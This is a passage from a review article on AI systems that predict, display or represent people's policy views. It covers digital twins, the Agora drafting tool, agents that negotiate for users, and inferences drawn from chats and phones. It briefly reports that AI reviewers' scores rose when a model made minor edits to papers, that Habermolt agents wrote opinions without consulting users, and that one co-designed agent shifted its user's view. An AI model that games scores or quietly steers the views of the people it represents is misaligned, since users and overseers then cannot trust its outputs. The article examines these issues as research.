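### Accepting a decision without agreeing with it

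Even if a better analysis confirmed that opinions stayed the same, people might still have become more accepting of the decision. Marta's view on the minimum wage depends on what she thinks it would do to workers, prices and jobs, while her view of the decision depends on whether everyone had a say and whether the people on the other side had reasons. After hearing a recording of a café owner worried about wages, she could come to believe that an opponent is sincere without learning anything new about the policy.

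Several participants reacted this way. One said that other people's backgrounds helped explain their views, "but I still disagree". Another, who saw no display, felt obliged to respect the decisions but free to protest against them. Fulay and colleagues consider openness to other perspectives a better goal for such systems than persuasion. By that standard, a display succeeds if it raises acceptance without changing opinions.

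For some people, though, accepting a decision is connected to agreeing with the policy. One participant rejected majority support as a justification because it left out whether the policy would be good for business. People who think this way may accept an unwelcome decision only if they hear better arguments for it, and those arguments could also change their opinion of the policy.

### Predictions and stories on the same screen

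The experiment compared the whole display with no display, so it cannot separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the stories. People who saw no display got a result with very little explanation, and almost any extra information might have increased their trust. One of them said a percentage and some reasons would have made the result more believable.

Removing the predictions from the screen would not fully separate their effect from that of the stories, because the predictions helped determine which stories people saw. Under the published prompt, the model receives the reasoning behind its prediction and must choose the two interview passages that best support that prediction, preferring personal experiences to statements of opinion.

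If the model predicts 68% support for free buses from Marta, it will probably select the story about her mother's fares and leave out her complaint about parking. People who open her profile will then find the prediction more convincing than the full interview would justify. They can check from the excerpts that Marta said something consistent with the prediction, but they can't see what she said against free buses.

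Participants said that voices made people seem real and conveyed emotions that text did not, which suggests that the recordings mattered a great deal. People who listened to more audio felt more connected to others and reported more change in their own views. But participants chose how long to listen, so those who were already more open to other views may have listened longer.

Other participants valued seeing the spread of opinion. One praised being able to "see how people voted", but the avatars' positions showed predicted support, not votes. If viewers mistake predictions for votes, an inaccurate model could mislead them about how much support a proposal has.

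The display also had a "Disagree with prediction?" control, which recorded objections to predictions of participants' own views, and a question about how they thought each featured person would vote. The article doesn't report results for either. The researchers interviewed 22 participants afterwards, but the published findings include almost nothing about how people felt about their own predicted position. Even without a comparison group, it would be useful to know how often people used the control and how far off the rejected predictions were.

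An experiment could isolate the effect of showing predictions of others' views by giving everyone the same profiles and recordings and varying only the avatars' positions. One group would see the avatars placed by predicted support, another by the support people had reported, and a third in no particular order. To test own-view predictions, the researchers could interview everyone but leave out the blue avatar for a random half, who would serve as the control group. The same approach would work for Ravi and colleagues' drafting game, which uses a similar display.

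Such an experiment would need many more people. With about 45 people per group, a study can reliably detect differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.2, which is plausible for one detail of a complicated screen, would take about 400 people per group.

### Other studies that show people their own predicted views

A limited search, mostly of preprints, found no randomised experiment that isolates the effect of showing people AI predictions of their own policy views, though some studies show people such predictions for other purposes.

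The closest study is *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* by Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), who examined whether digital twins could take over some of the work of people who answer surveys for a living. Eighty-eight participants gave demographic information and completed three surveys on subjects such as the death penalty, healthcare costs and terrorism. GPT-4o then predicted how each participant would answer 43 more questions. When the model assigned a probability above 75% to its chosen answer, as it did for about half the questions, the system filled in that answer for the participant.

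Participants then answered those questions themselves and saw the twin's answer only afterwards. On a seven-point scale, their answers differed from the twin's by an average of 0.97 points, or about 16% of the scale's range. That is close to the average error of 17 points in the study by Fulay and colleagues. The model's hidden predictions were off by 1.47 points on the questions the system left to participants, so people mainly saw the twin's more accurate answers.

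About 61% of participants said the twin's answers often matched their own, and another 32% said they sometimes did. But only 6% would fully trust a twin to make decisions for them, while 42% would let it make some decisions under their supervision and 25% would not trust it with any. Evidently, many people who find a twin fairly accurate are unwilling to let it act for them. One participant expected to trust it more after seeing it make similar choices repeatedly.

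Because participants answered before seeing the twin's answer, the study can't measure assimilation. Chan and colleagues could have measured it by asking some of the questions again later and randomly choosing which of the twin's answers to reveal.

A chatbot can also infer political views from conversations about other things. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. Two models then inferred each student's political views from the conversations. 71% of the students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences as at least somewhat accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's.

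The researchers were studying whether models adapt political explanations to the user. The models inferred students' general political views, not their views on particular policies. When a model had inferred a student's views accurately, the student rated its explanations as reflecting those views more, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. A predicted view can thus affect what people read even when they never see the prediction.

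*Me, My Echo Chamber, and I* (Gillani, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) used an experimental design that could help separate the effects of the parts of a policy display. In the experiment, 93 politically active Twitter users guessed their position on a map of political accounts, then saw their true position and a score for the political diversity of their connections. One group saw a grey map, another saw the accounts coloured by inferred ideology, and a third saw the coloured map with suggestions of accounts to follow. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of showing inferred ideology.

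Gillani and colleagues measured whom participants followed, which links they shared and what they believed about their connections, but not their views on policies. A week later, people who had received suggestions followed a more politically diverse set of accounts. They had also become less likely to think that most of their connections shared their views, although the researchers had hoped to make people more aware of their echo chambers. Participants who became more convinced that their connections were like-minded had less diverse connections two to three weeks later.

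## Showing how other people would probably judge a policy draft

Fulay and colleagues arranged avatars by predicted support for a proposal after people had voted on it. In Agora, which Ravi and colleagues presented in March 2026, the avatars move whenever users change the proposal they are writing. The system is meant to give people practice at finding policies that others can accept.

### How a draft moves the avatars

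The avatars represent 90 American workers. As in the study by Fulay and colleagues, an AI interviewer had asked the workers about their lives, the minimum wage and hiring. Some questions were about personal experiences, such as whether immigration policy had ever affected them or someone close to them.

Suppose Marta writes "Raise the minimum wage to $25 an hour." A language model predicts how much each interviewee would agree with her exact wording, again from 0 to 100, and the system places the avatars accordingly. The model also writes a short explanation that mentions anything that might make the person more likely to agree.

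Marta can click on an avatar to read a summary and hear clips from the interview. If a shop owner near the low end worries about payroll, Marta might add a subsidy for small businesses. The model then makes a new prediction for every interviewee, the avatars shift, and she can revise again.

Under the published prompt, the model gives the number before the explanation, so it may write the explanation to justify a number it has already chosen. The model is also supposed to return zero if a draft is totally unrelated to what someone talked about, which is the same score as for total disagreement. Unless the interface filters out such cases, a person whose view is unknown would appear as one of the firmest opponents.

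### What the students wrote

Ravi and colleagues tested Agora on 44 university students. They asked them to win as much predicted support as possible for two drafts, first on the minimum wage and then on hiring. One group used the full system, while the comparison group saw only how predicted support was distributed, without profiles or voices.

Both groups therefore saw predictions. The experiment measures the effect of adding the people behind the predictions, but it can't measure the effect of the predictions themselves because it had no control group with the predictions hidden.

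Students filled in questionnaires about what they had learned, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored their drafts. It rated whether a draft was a valid policy statement (V, 0 or 1), how specific it was (S, 0 to 3), how well it gave reasons (J, 0 to 2) and whether it acknowledged other perspectives (P, 0 or 1). The overall quality score was:

Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3

Suppose Marta writes "Raise the minimum wage to $18 because full-time workers can't afford rent." The draft gets 2 points for specificity, 2 for justification and none for perspectives, for a score of 0.56. Adding the clause "and help small businesses that can't afford the increase" would raise the score by at least a third of the scale, to 0.89 or higher.

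| Measure | Full system | Distribution only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding of others (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.72 | 0.032 |
| Overall draft quality (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.053 |
| Acknowledged other perspectives (0–1) | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Specificity (0–3) | 1.68 | 1.57 | 0.635 |
| Justification (0–2) | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.618 |
| Validity (0–1) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.543 |
| Predicted support at the end | about 70–75% | about 70–75% | not reported |

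Students who could open profiles acknowledged other perspectives more often, which is the study's clearest result. The difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, and it accounts for nearly four-fifths of the gap in overall quality. The scoring has been checked only lightly. Claude's scores closely matched those of two human coders, but the comparison used the same 12 statements that the coders had used to refine the scoring rules.

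The result on understanding others is weaker. Of the five self-report scales, only this one showed a significant difference. If the full system had no effect on any of the scales, and the scales were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would still be about 15%. One item also asked whether students understood how the interviewees' experiences had shaped their responses, which the comparison group had little opportunity to learn. The students rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict what an interviewee would say.

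The study also didn't test students afterwards without the tool, so it can't show whether they became better at finding consensus. In both groups, drafts on hiring, the second topic, were worse than those on the minimum wage, possibly because students knew less about hiring or were getting tired.

### Learning, persuasion and chasing the score

Suppose Marta starts with $25 and ends with $18 plus a subsidy. Her final draft doesn't show why she made the change. She may have learned that many people object to $25, while still wanting it herself. The shop owner may have persuaded her that $25 is too high. Or she may just have noticed that the avatars move the right way when the number falls.

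Agora's design can't show whether students were persuaded, because the questionnaires before and after the task asked them to list each policy's benefits and drawbacks, but not whether they supported it. A student can add a drawback to the list without changing sides. The drafts don't reveal students' own positions either, because the task was to win support. One student who strongly favoured a higher minimum wage deliberately worked as a neutral policymaker would.

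The design is a little better at separating learning what others think from trying to raise the score. Both groups reached about the same predicted support, although the comparison group knew almost nothing about the interviewees' reasons. One person in the comparison group described adding words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself". A rising score is therefore poor evidence that someone has learned what others think.

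Acknowledging other perspectives is better evidence, but students may also have mentioned objections because that moved the avatars. A user can have both motives in a single session. One user of the full system first tried to get the highest score and later tried to find common ground between two groups.

A few additions would separate persuasion, learning and trying to raise the score. Researchers could detect persuasion by privately asking Marta, before and after the task, which minimum wage she would choose. They could measure learning by having her guess the positions of interviewees she hasn't seen and checking her guesses against their real answers. To measure the effect of trying to raise the score, they could show all users the same display but ask a random half to write the policy they think best.

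### What a higher score means

Users can raise a score without improving the policy. *Review Arcade* (2026) tested for a similar problem in AI reviews of scientific papers. A model edited the papers over ten rounds, with instructions not to make profound changes to the content. Scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. Several Agora users also found that small changes in wording affected the avatars' responses, and one concluded that saying less seemed to work better.

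Real people respond to wording too, so some of the extra support may be genuine. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained a model to write sales text using feedback from a simulated audience. Real people preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Writing for simulated readers therefore helped only modestly with real ones, and choosing a product description is very different from supporting a law.

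Trying many drafts also inflates the best score. Suppose 20 versions would all get 60% average support from the real interviewees, and the predicted average for each version has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the 20 predictions would be about 67.5% on average. The inflation would be smaller if similar drafts shared the same errors, as they probably do, but a user who keeps the highest-scoring draft should still expect its real support to be lower than predicted.

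### Four avatars on the wrong side

Ravi and colleagues compared predictions with the interviewees' stated initial positions and found an average accuracy of 82%. Fulay and colleagues report the same figure, but both systems use 90 interviews on overlapping subjects, so the two results may not be independent. Ravi and colleagues' project page, which describes a version about only the minimum wage, gives 85%.

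If Marta sees 20 avatars and accuracy is 82%, we should expect about four of them (3.6 on average) to be on the wrong side of the line. If the errors are independent, about three-quarters of such displays will have between two and five misplaced avatars, and about one in 50 will have none.

How accurately the display shows total support depends on which people the model gets wrong. Suppose 12 of the 20 people really support Marta's draft, and the model's predictions are 80% accurate, so it gets four people wrong. If it misclassifies two supporters and two opponents, the display still shows 12 supporters. If all four are supporters, the display shows only eight, which makes a majority look like a minority. If all four are opponents, it shows 16.

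Errors can also cluster in one social group. Suppose five of the 20 people earn close to the minimum wage, and all four errors are among them. The model is right about only one of those five, but about all 15 others. If Marta opens the five profiles to find out what low-paid workers want, she will get nearly the opposite of the truth. She might then try to please them with a change that most of them would dislike.

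*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives some reason to expect such clustering. In this large test of digital twins, Peng and colleagues found that predictions were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. If Agora has the same weakness, it will misjudge low-paid workers most often, and they have the most at stake in a minimum-wage policy. Reporting accuracy separately by income would help, but 90 interviews allow only a rough estimate. With 20 low-paid interviewees and one proposal, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points.

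The recordings may not help Marta spot a misplaced avatar, because Agora also selects some clips to fit its predictions. When it combines clips from several people into a group recording, its prompt requires clips that match the group's predicted stance.

The avatars also pose a privacy risk to the people they represent. The avatars are anonymous but use real voices, so a listener who recognises a voice could think the speaker holds a position that only the model has assigned to them. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully dealt with privacy.

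### Predicting support for a draft nobody has read

The 82% accuracy applies to positions the interviewees had already stated, and nobody asked them about $18 with a subsidy for small businesses. To guide Marta's revisions, the model has to predict how much each change would raise or lower each person's support, and its accuracy on the original positions doesn't show that it can.

Predictions of change could be more or less accurate than predictions of the original position. If the model places the shop owner 15 points too low on every draft, the errors cancel and the predicted change is correct. But it might place the owner correctly at 20 on the first draft, then fail to predict that the subsidy would raise the owner's support to 60. One student suspected a similar error after adding a subsidy for small businesses, because the model responded as though the subsidy weren't there.

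Models have done poorly at simulating how people change their minds. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people gave their views on topics such as universal basic income, read three messages from peers and answered again. AI personas with the same traits and starting positions did not reproduce the changes well. Jang and colleagues found that their simulated citizens discounted arguments attributed to peers. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, the twins also responded less than real people did when asked to consider the other side.

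Those studies tested whether a model can predict a change of mind about a fixed question. Agora instead predicts how someone whose views stay the same would respond to a changed proposal. This may be easier, especially if the interviewee said what they objected to. Researchers could test Agora's predictions by sending the students' first and final drafts to the original interviewees and comparing the real change in support with the predicted one. Ravi and colleagues suggest, as future work, asking interviewees for feedback on how the system portrays these shifts.

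### Other displays of particular people's views

Few other systems show people predictions about particular individuals. One of the most similar is *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which deals with the rules of an online forum instead of public policy. It helps volunteer Reddit moderators decide whether to remove reported comments. A model predicts how each member of the team would rule on a comment, and moderators can open a histogram of the predictions. The tool recommends a panel vote when the team seems likely to split. An earlier system, *Jury Learning* (2022), also predicted individual people's judgments and let moderators choose the make-up of a simulated jury.

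Six moderators tried Venire for about 20 minutes, acting as newcomers to a forum with a rule against rudeness. The model was 75% accurate on the comments they saw. Three moderators said the predictions did not sway their view of whether to remove a comment, but five said the predictions influenced whether they started a panel. One said that when they were unsure and the model seemed certain, they would probably go with its prediction. Two tried to decide before looking at the predictions.

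These six people were describing their own behaviour, and there was no comparison group, so we don't know how much the predictions changed their rulings. Moderators also have a reason to follow such predictions that Marta lacks. They are supposed to apply a shared rule consistently, so their colleagues' likely rulings help show what the rule means in practice. Marta is free to want a $25 minimum wage even if all 90 interviewees oppose it. To reduce bias, Venire hides colleagues' real votes until a moderator has voted, but moderators can see the predicted votes before voting.

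Other studies show participants the views of invented people. *The Empty Chair* (2025) added AI-generated stakeholders to students' discussions of university sustainability policy. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, by Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), participants discussed AI safety budgets with agents voicing synthetic personas and changed their own policy views. Invented people's opinions can influence a discussion, but they can't be checked against what those people really think, because the people don't exist.

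*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents write opinions on behalf of real users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes, then joins new discussions, often without consulting the user again. Opinions written without a new interview were more alike, with an average similarity score of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Someone reading them could easily conclude that the users agree more than they do, although the researchers did not measure readers' reactions. Users can correct what their agent has written, but only 8 of 91 had ever done so.

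## How people judge an AI's account of their own views

Few of Habermolt's users corrected what their agents had written, which may mean that the agents represented them well or that the users didn't check. Anthis and colleagues got more direct evidence by having AI agents speak for people in a policy discussion, then asking those people how accurate their agent had been. Such an agent makes an own-view prediction in words, because it has to guess what its user would say about topics they never discussed.

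### An agent that argues for its user

The 746 participants were American adults, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. They divided a budget among four priorities for AI policy. The priorities for the economy were growth, protection of human work, taxes on AI companies and a universal basic income. A participant might give 40% to protecting human work, 30% to a basic income, 20% to taxes and 10% to growth. An agent running on Gemini 3.6 Flash interviewed each participant about the topic, then argued on their behalf in a discussion with agents representing invented people. Each agent sent one message per round, and a neutral "Policy Writer" agent revised the group's budget as the discussion went on.

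Every participant also tried two other processes, in random order and on randomly chosen topics. In the direct discussion, they spoke for themselves in a group with four agents playing invented people. In the single-AI process, the Policy Writer interviewed them and then wrote the budget alone.

Participants' average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 with the direct discussion, 6.9 with representation by an agent and 6.1 with the single AI. Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, conclude that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and the direct discussion. That figure comes from one questionnaire, and their other measures of satisfaction give lower percentages. The table shows how far each process scored above the single AI, in standard deviations.

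| Measure | Direct discussion | Represented by an agent | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.57 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Perceived fairness | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |

At the end, participants generally rated the agent's account of their opinions as accurate and found little in its messages that they wouldn't have said themselves. But these ratings explained almost none of their preference for the direct discussion, so people can find an agent accurate and still want to speak for themselves.

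Some of their comments suggest why. One participant felt they had "no agency in the discussion", and another thought their agent had been "steamrolled". The researchers also varied how cooperative the agents were, and people with less cooperative agents were more favourable to being represented. An agent could state Marta's opening position correctly, then accept a compromise that she would have refused. A single question about accuracy doesn't separate how well an agent states someone's views from how well it negotiates for them.

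The outcome of the discussion is also a poor guide to how well the agent did. In 6,000 discussions among agents for simulated people, the final budget overlapped with the represented person's budget by 75.0% on average, compared with 68.8% for budgets from groups in which that person had no agent. If Marta sees a final budget close to hers, she may credit her agent with agreement that would mostly have existed without it.

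All the accuracy ratings came from the people the agents represented. A stricter test would have each agent divide the budget as its user would, then compare the result with the division the user had already entered.

### Agents that people help to design

Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, compared people's opinions of their agents with a separate check of the agents' answers. Twelve people in the UK each helped design an agent that would represent their preferences about household energy. They answered a survey about their values, personality, home and attitudes. GPT-5 turned each person's answers into a description, which that person then corrected in an interview of about an hour.

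The participant and the agent then answered the same three questions, such as whether poorer households should get a cheaper "social tariff" for energy. If their answers clearly differed, software rewrote the description using what the participant had said, and the agent answered again. Some agents kept answering in favour of a social tariff until the description included their user's preference for other kinds of help.

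Afterwards, ten of the twelve participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. But when participants and agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios, how often their answers matched ranged from nearly always to almost never across participants.

The agents' errors were systematic. They never chose "neither" when asked whether they supported or opposed a proposal, though people sometimes did. They also gave strong opinions more often than people, and their answers varied less. One proposal was to slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides on it, the agent supported it and the user opposed it. The interviews had not covered electric cars, so the agents based their answers on general values and the needs of the grid, while people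 worried about needing their car urgently.

People's answers to unfamiliar questions vary over time, so a disagreement between a person and their agent doesn't always mean that the agent was wrong. One participant opposed social tariffs in the interview but was neutral about them in the later survey. The agent's survey answer matched the interview. But if people's inconsistency were the only cause of disagreement, we would expect disagreements about car charging to go in both directions.

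Fell calls the design process an "overtrust engine". Participants mostly saw their agent succeed, because the process repaired the failures they noticed, and they never saw the results of the later check. They may also have wanted the agent to work well because they had helped to build it. No participant could see that the agents resembled one another. If Marta's agent supports slower charging for sensible reasons, she cannot know that everyone else's agent does too.

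The explanation is plausible, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. Researchers could test this by giving everyone an equally accurate agent and letting only a random half help design it. Twelve participants are also too few to estimate how common such overtrust is.

### Finding a twin accurate without trusting it

The survey workers in the study by Chan and colleagues were much warier. Although 60.7% found that their twin often matched them, only 5.7% fully trusted it. About 49% were interested in using one in future, and 67% said they wanted better accuracy.

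These answers are consistent with one another. Suppose a twin votes on 20 city proposals on Marta's behalf and matches her choice about 90% of the time. She could truthfully say that it often votes as she would, but it would still cast about two votes she disagrees with, and she wouldn't know which two. Her willingness to delegate therefore depends on how much those errors would matter and whether she could catch them.

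The two studies also used different questions. Thinking that an agent represents your preferences well is a weaker commitment than letting it decide. The participants' experiences differed too. Chan's participants saw their twin's mistakes one by one and couldn't correct them, while Fell's had corrected their agents by the end of their interviews. Either difference could account for much of the gap in enthusiasm.

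### When people dislike an accurate inference

Models can also infer things about people who never asked to be represented. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could conclude from their past conversations. Their software extracted facts from a person's messages, then drew conclusions that went beyond those facts. For instance, it might infer from a request for help with a sick-leave email that the user feels under pressure at work. The conclusions covered people's identities, personality traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals.

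Each participant rated about twelve inferences. Participants picked half of these because they stood out, and the software picked the other half for their sensitivity. Participants rated 77.2% of the 215 inferences as accurate. Neither half was a random sample, so this figure isn't the model's overall accuracy.

Most reactions were positive. Participants were more interested than upset, and their comfort averaged about 4 out of 5. Yet 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Participants were least comfortable with the 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, for which comfort averaged 1.74. It averaged 3.17 for inferences they found intrusive but unsurprising, although there were only 12 of these. When an inference surprised people, they wondered how the system could have worked it out and what else it might infer.

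Some accurate inferences were also unwelcome. Participants considered 23 of the 166 accurate inferences (13.9%) not useful for the system to know, which Monteiro and colleagues call an "overstep". Some people used ChatGPT for work and did not want it to draw conclusions about their families. Others saw no reason for it to know harmless details, such as how they made plans. One participant objected to an inference about legal records and gender identity because of the political climate.

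Wrong inferences also made people uncomfortable. One participant had pasted a job advertisement into the chat, and the model treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. It also treated another participant's single request as a habit. That participant wanted to be able to reply, "chat, you're wrong".

People also cared who would use the inferences. Average comfort was 3.75 for the chatbot's own provider, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that would act on the information. Marta might accept a private prediction of her view on free buses but object if her neighbours or a political campaign could see it. Agora and the display by Fulay and colleagues show users predictions about other people, so designers should ask those people how they feel about being shown, as well as asking users what they think of the display.

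In a much larger study, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), 465 Americans installed an app that analysed their contacts, location, calendar and some of their photos. Models then produced five inferences about each person. Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as completely accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate.

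People were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences a system made about them, but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Overall, accuracy and comfort were weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.263. People who disliked an accurate inference usually did so because the subject was private. Some didn't mind a flattering mistake, such as an overestimate of their income.

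The correlation doesn't show that accuracy makes people comfortable, because people may also be quicker to call an inference accurate if they like it. An experiment with made-up predictions about people's investing supports this explanation. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* reports that participants randomly given unfavourable predictions rated them 1.19 points less valid, on a seven-point scale, than participants given favourable ones did. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) reports that participants in the same experiment also found favourable predictions more personal, reliable and useful.

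Only about 2.4% of the smartphone inferences (roughly 56) concerned politics. In one, the model guessed that someone leaned Democratic partly because of how their neighbourhood had voted. Such a guess may well be correct, but it reflects the neighbourhood more than the person. If the person marks it as accurate, that confirms the guess but doesn't show that the model detected anything particular to them.

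### Why a vague description can seem accurate

Jain and colleagues asked students to judge a paragraph that a model had written about their politics. The researchers had prompted the model to take its "best guess" from two weeks of chats, infer as much as possible and write no more than 100 words. Students could rate the paragraph from very inaccurate to very accurate, or say that the model hadn't inferred any of their views. The 71% who rated GPT-4.1 Mini's paragraph as at least somewhat accurate were judging a whole description, not a prediction about one policy.

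Suppose a model tells Marta that she cares about fairness, worries about the cost of living and prefers practical solutions to party slogans. She may think of her mother's bus fares and find the description perceptive. But Tomas, who opposes free buses, could think of his taxes and agree with all of it. Most people would accept the description because they can fill in the details themselves.

People accept general statements as descriptions of themselves when someone presents them as personal, which psychologists call the Barnum effect or Forer effect. Fell suspects that this effect contributed to his participants' trust. The descriptions were also often flattering. One participant wasn't sure about being "calm and emotionally stable", and others were torn between enjoying the compliment and correcting it.

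The predictions in the investing experiment were fictitious, but they still seemed personal to participants, who rated them 0.23 points higher on how personal they seemed than on how valid they seemed. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe those attributed to AI, even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about AI and the paranormal. Some people may be more willing than others to accept any account of themselves.

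That willingness makes ratings like those from Jain's students harder to interpret. Students who found a model's guess more accurate also tended to say that its explanations reflected their views better. This could mean that the guesses were good, but the same pattern would appear if some students rated everything generously, and the published analysis doesn't adjust for how generously each student rates.

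Researchers can separate the two explanations by using a *control description*, which the model wrote for someone else. They show each person this description and the one written for them, unlabeled and in random order, and ask how accurate each is. The two descriptions should be equally long, specific and flattering. The difference between the ratings measures how much of the apparent accuracy depends on the description being about the right person.

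If 71% of students accept their own description and 60% accept someone else's, the match between person and description accounts for only 11 percentage points. If 20% accept someone else's, it accounts for 51. Researchers could also ask people to pick which of two descriptions is theirs. With 38 students, guessing would produce about 19 correct choices, and students would need at least 26 to rule out luck at the usual 5% level.

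If the control is a description of a liberal, a conservative will easily reject it, so a large difference may show only that the model identified the right party. A harder test would use a description of someone of the same party, age and education. If Marta can tell her description from that person's, the model has captured something about her beyond those traits.

A control can also be useful for individual answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compares digital twins with a baseline that predicts the average answer to each question for everyone. The baseline was 92.6% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own earlier answers, while the language model was 89.0% as accurate. So on many questions, Marta could see a prediction close to her own view even if the model had used nothing she told it.

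An experiment by Anthis and colleagues shows how much a control can matter when measuring how well policies represent people, although the ratings came from a language model playing invented people. Agents wrote rules for groups of AI systems, and each simulated person then looked for the rule they most wanted. They found it in 90% of their own group's policies, but also in 69% of the policies written by groups they had no part in. One reason is that 916 of the 1,000 policies required human approval for certain actions, so anyone who wanted such a rule would nearly always find it.

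None of the human accuracy ratings in these studies came with a control description, but they are still informative when the claims are specific. A twin's answer of 2 is plainly wrong if the person answered 6, and participants in the smartphone study readily rejected claims about their income or address. The ratings are least informative for broad summaries of someone's values or politics, which a designer might naturally put at the top of a profile.

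Another possible safeguard is to show people the evidence for an inference. Monteiro and colleagues let participants trace each inference back to their messages, and *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) used a graph that linked the values a model had extracted from someone's chats to the evidence for them. Marta could then notice that a claim about her politics came from one complaint about parking. However, evidence chosen to support a claim can make a weak inference more convincing, as with the interview excerpts in the display by Fulay and colleagues.

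### Whether people changed their own views

Of these studies, only the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues measured people's policy views before and after an AI represented them.

| Study | What people judged | Measure of change in their own views |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues | An agent speaking for them | Budget division before and after |
| Fell | An agent they helped to design | None, though some changed their minds in interviews |
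| Chan and colleagues | A twin's survey answers | None |
| Jain and colleagues | A paragraph about their politics | None |
| Monteiro and colleagues | Inferences from their chats | None |
| Radway and colleagues | Inferences from their phones | Willingness to share data, but no policy views |

In the budget experiment, participants' divisions changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points in the direct discussion and 13.9 points when an agent represented them. Much of this could be ordinary variation. Suppose Marta first divides the budget 40, 30, 20 and 10, and later enters 30, 30, 25 and 15 because she doesn't remember her exact numbers. She has moved 10% of the budget without anyone influencing her. Such changes don't cancel out, because the average counts every change as positive.

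No group divided the same budget twice without going through any process, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the change the process caused. The 1.5-point difference between the two processes is more informative, since random variation should affect both about equally. It suggests that people change their views slightly more when they take part themselves.

Even that difference is weak evidence of assimilation, because participants read other agents' arguments and saw draft budgets, either of which could have changed their minds. To test for assimilation, the researchers could ask each agent to predict the budget its user wants, then hide that prediction from a random half of participants as a control.

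Fell saw people's views move toward those of their agents. One participant first supported a social tariff that would encourage people to use power at certain times, because it might stop them sitting in front of the television all day. The agent pointed out that some households can't easily change when they use electricity. The participant agreed that this would make things harder for them, then praised the agent for capturing "everything that I would want". Someone who saw only the final rating would conclude that the agent had predicted the participant's view, but the agent had at least partly changed that view.

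In this way, a process meant to correct an agent can change the user's views. The change is not necessarily a mistake, since the agent may have offered a good argument. The agent's influence would be easier to see if designers kept the user's first answer and recorded whether the agent or the user had changed position.

In the smartphone study, by contrast, participants became less willing to give apps access to their contacts, calendar, photos or location after seeing what models could infer, with the largest drop for photos. The study had no comparison group, and participants may have exaggerated their privacy concerns because they thought the researchers wanted to hear them, so seeing the inferences may not have caused the whole decline. But if people respond the same way to predictions of their policy views, some will keep their views and stop giving the system information about themselves.

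### How many people want AI to represent them

Participants in these studies had agreed to let an AI analyse or represent them, and other people might refuse. In 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked a wider group about this in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues survey, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. Not everyone answered every question.

About 31% of participants were comfortable having AI generate their arguments in community decisions, and 26.6% would let it represent those arguments. Only 9.5% would let it attend a meeting in their place. When asked to choose their preferred way of making community decisions, 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf and 8.4% wanted another person to. Some of the resistance is therefore to handing over the decision to anyone, human or AI. The most popular choice, at 49.7%, was an AI that helps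 people understand the issues while they decide for themselves.

People's answers also depend on what they compare AI with. In the same survey, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Agnew, the organisation's research director, reports a similar figure, 37%, from an earlier round that compared AI with government. Someone can think an AI would make better decisions than their politicians and still not want it to attend a meeting in their place.

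The Collective Intelligence Project recruited participants through Prolific. They were mostly urban and comfortable with technology, and two-thirds were under 35, so the figures don't describe the world's population. The organisation also warns against treating the survey as a nationally representative poll. A group like this is probably more open to AI than the general public, whose support for AI representatives may be even lower, but the survey can't establish that.

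In the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who had just tried an AI representative were evenly split on a hypothetical choice between using it and discussing the issues directly with other humans. Trying it may have made them like the idea more. Their choice also had no consequences because the budgets were not real, whereas missing a community meeting could affect someone's street or taxes.

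Many people want personal information from an AI before they decide. In the Global Dialogues survey, 77.2% said that an AI report on how a community decision would affect their household would make them more likely to get involved. Such a report might tell Marta how much her family would save on bus fares and how much more she would pay to park. It would predict the policy's effects, and Marta would work out for herself whether she supports it.

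## Autocomplete suggestions that carry an opinion

Many email and word-processing programs suggest how to finish a sentence, and the suggestion can include a political opinion. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes an example in which someone answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view,". The writing assistant suggested saying that it should be illegal because the US constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment.

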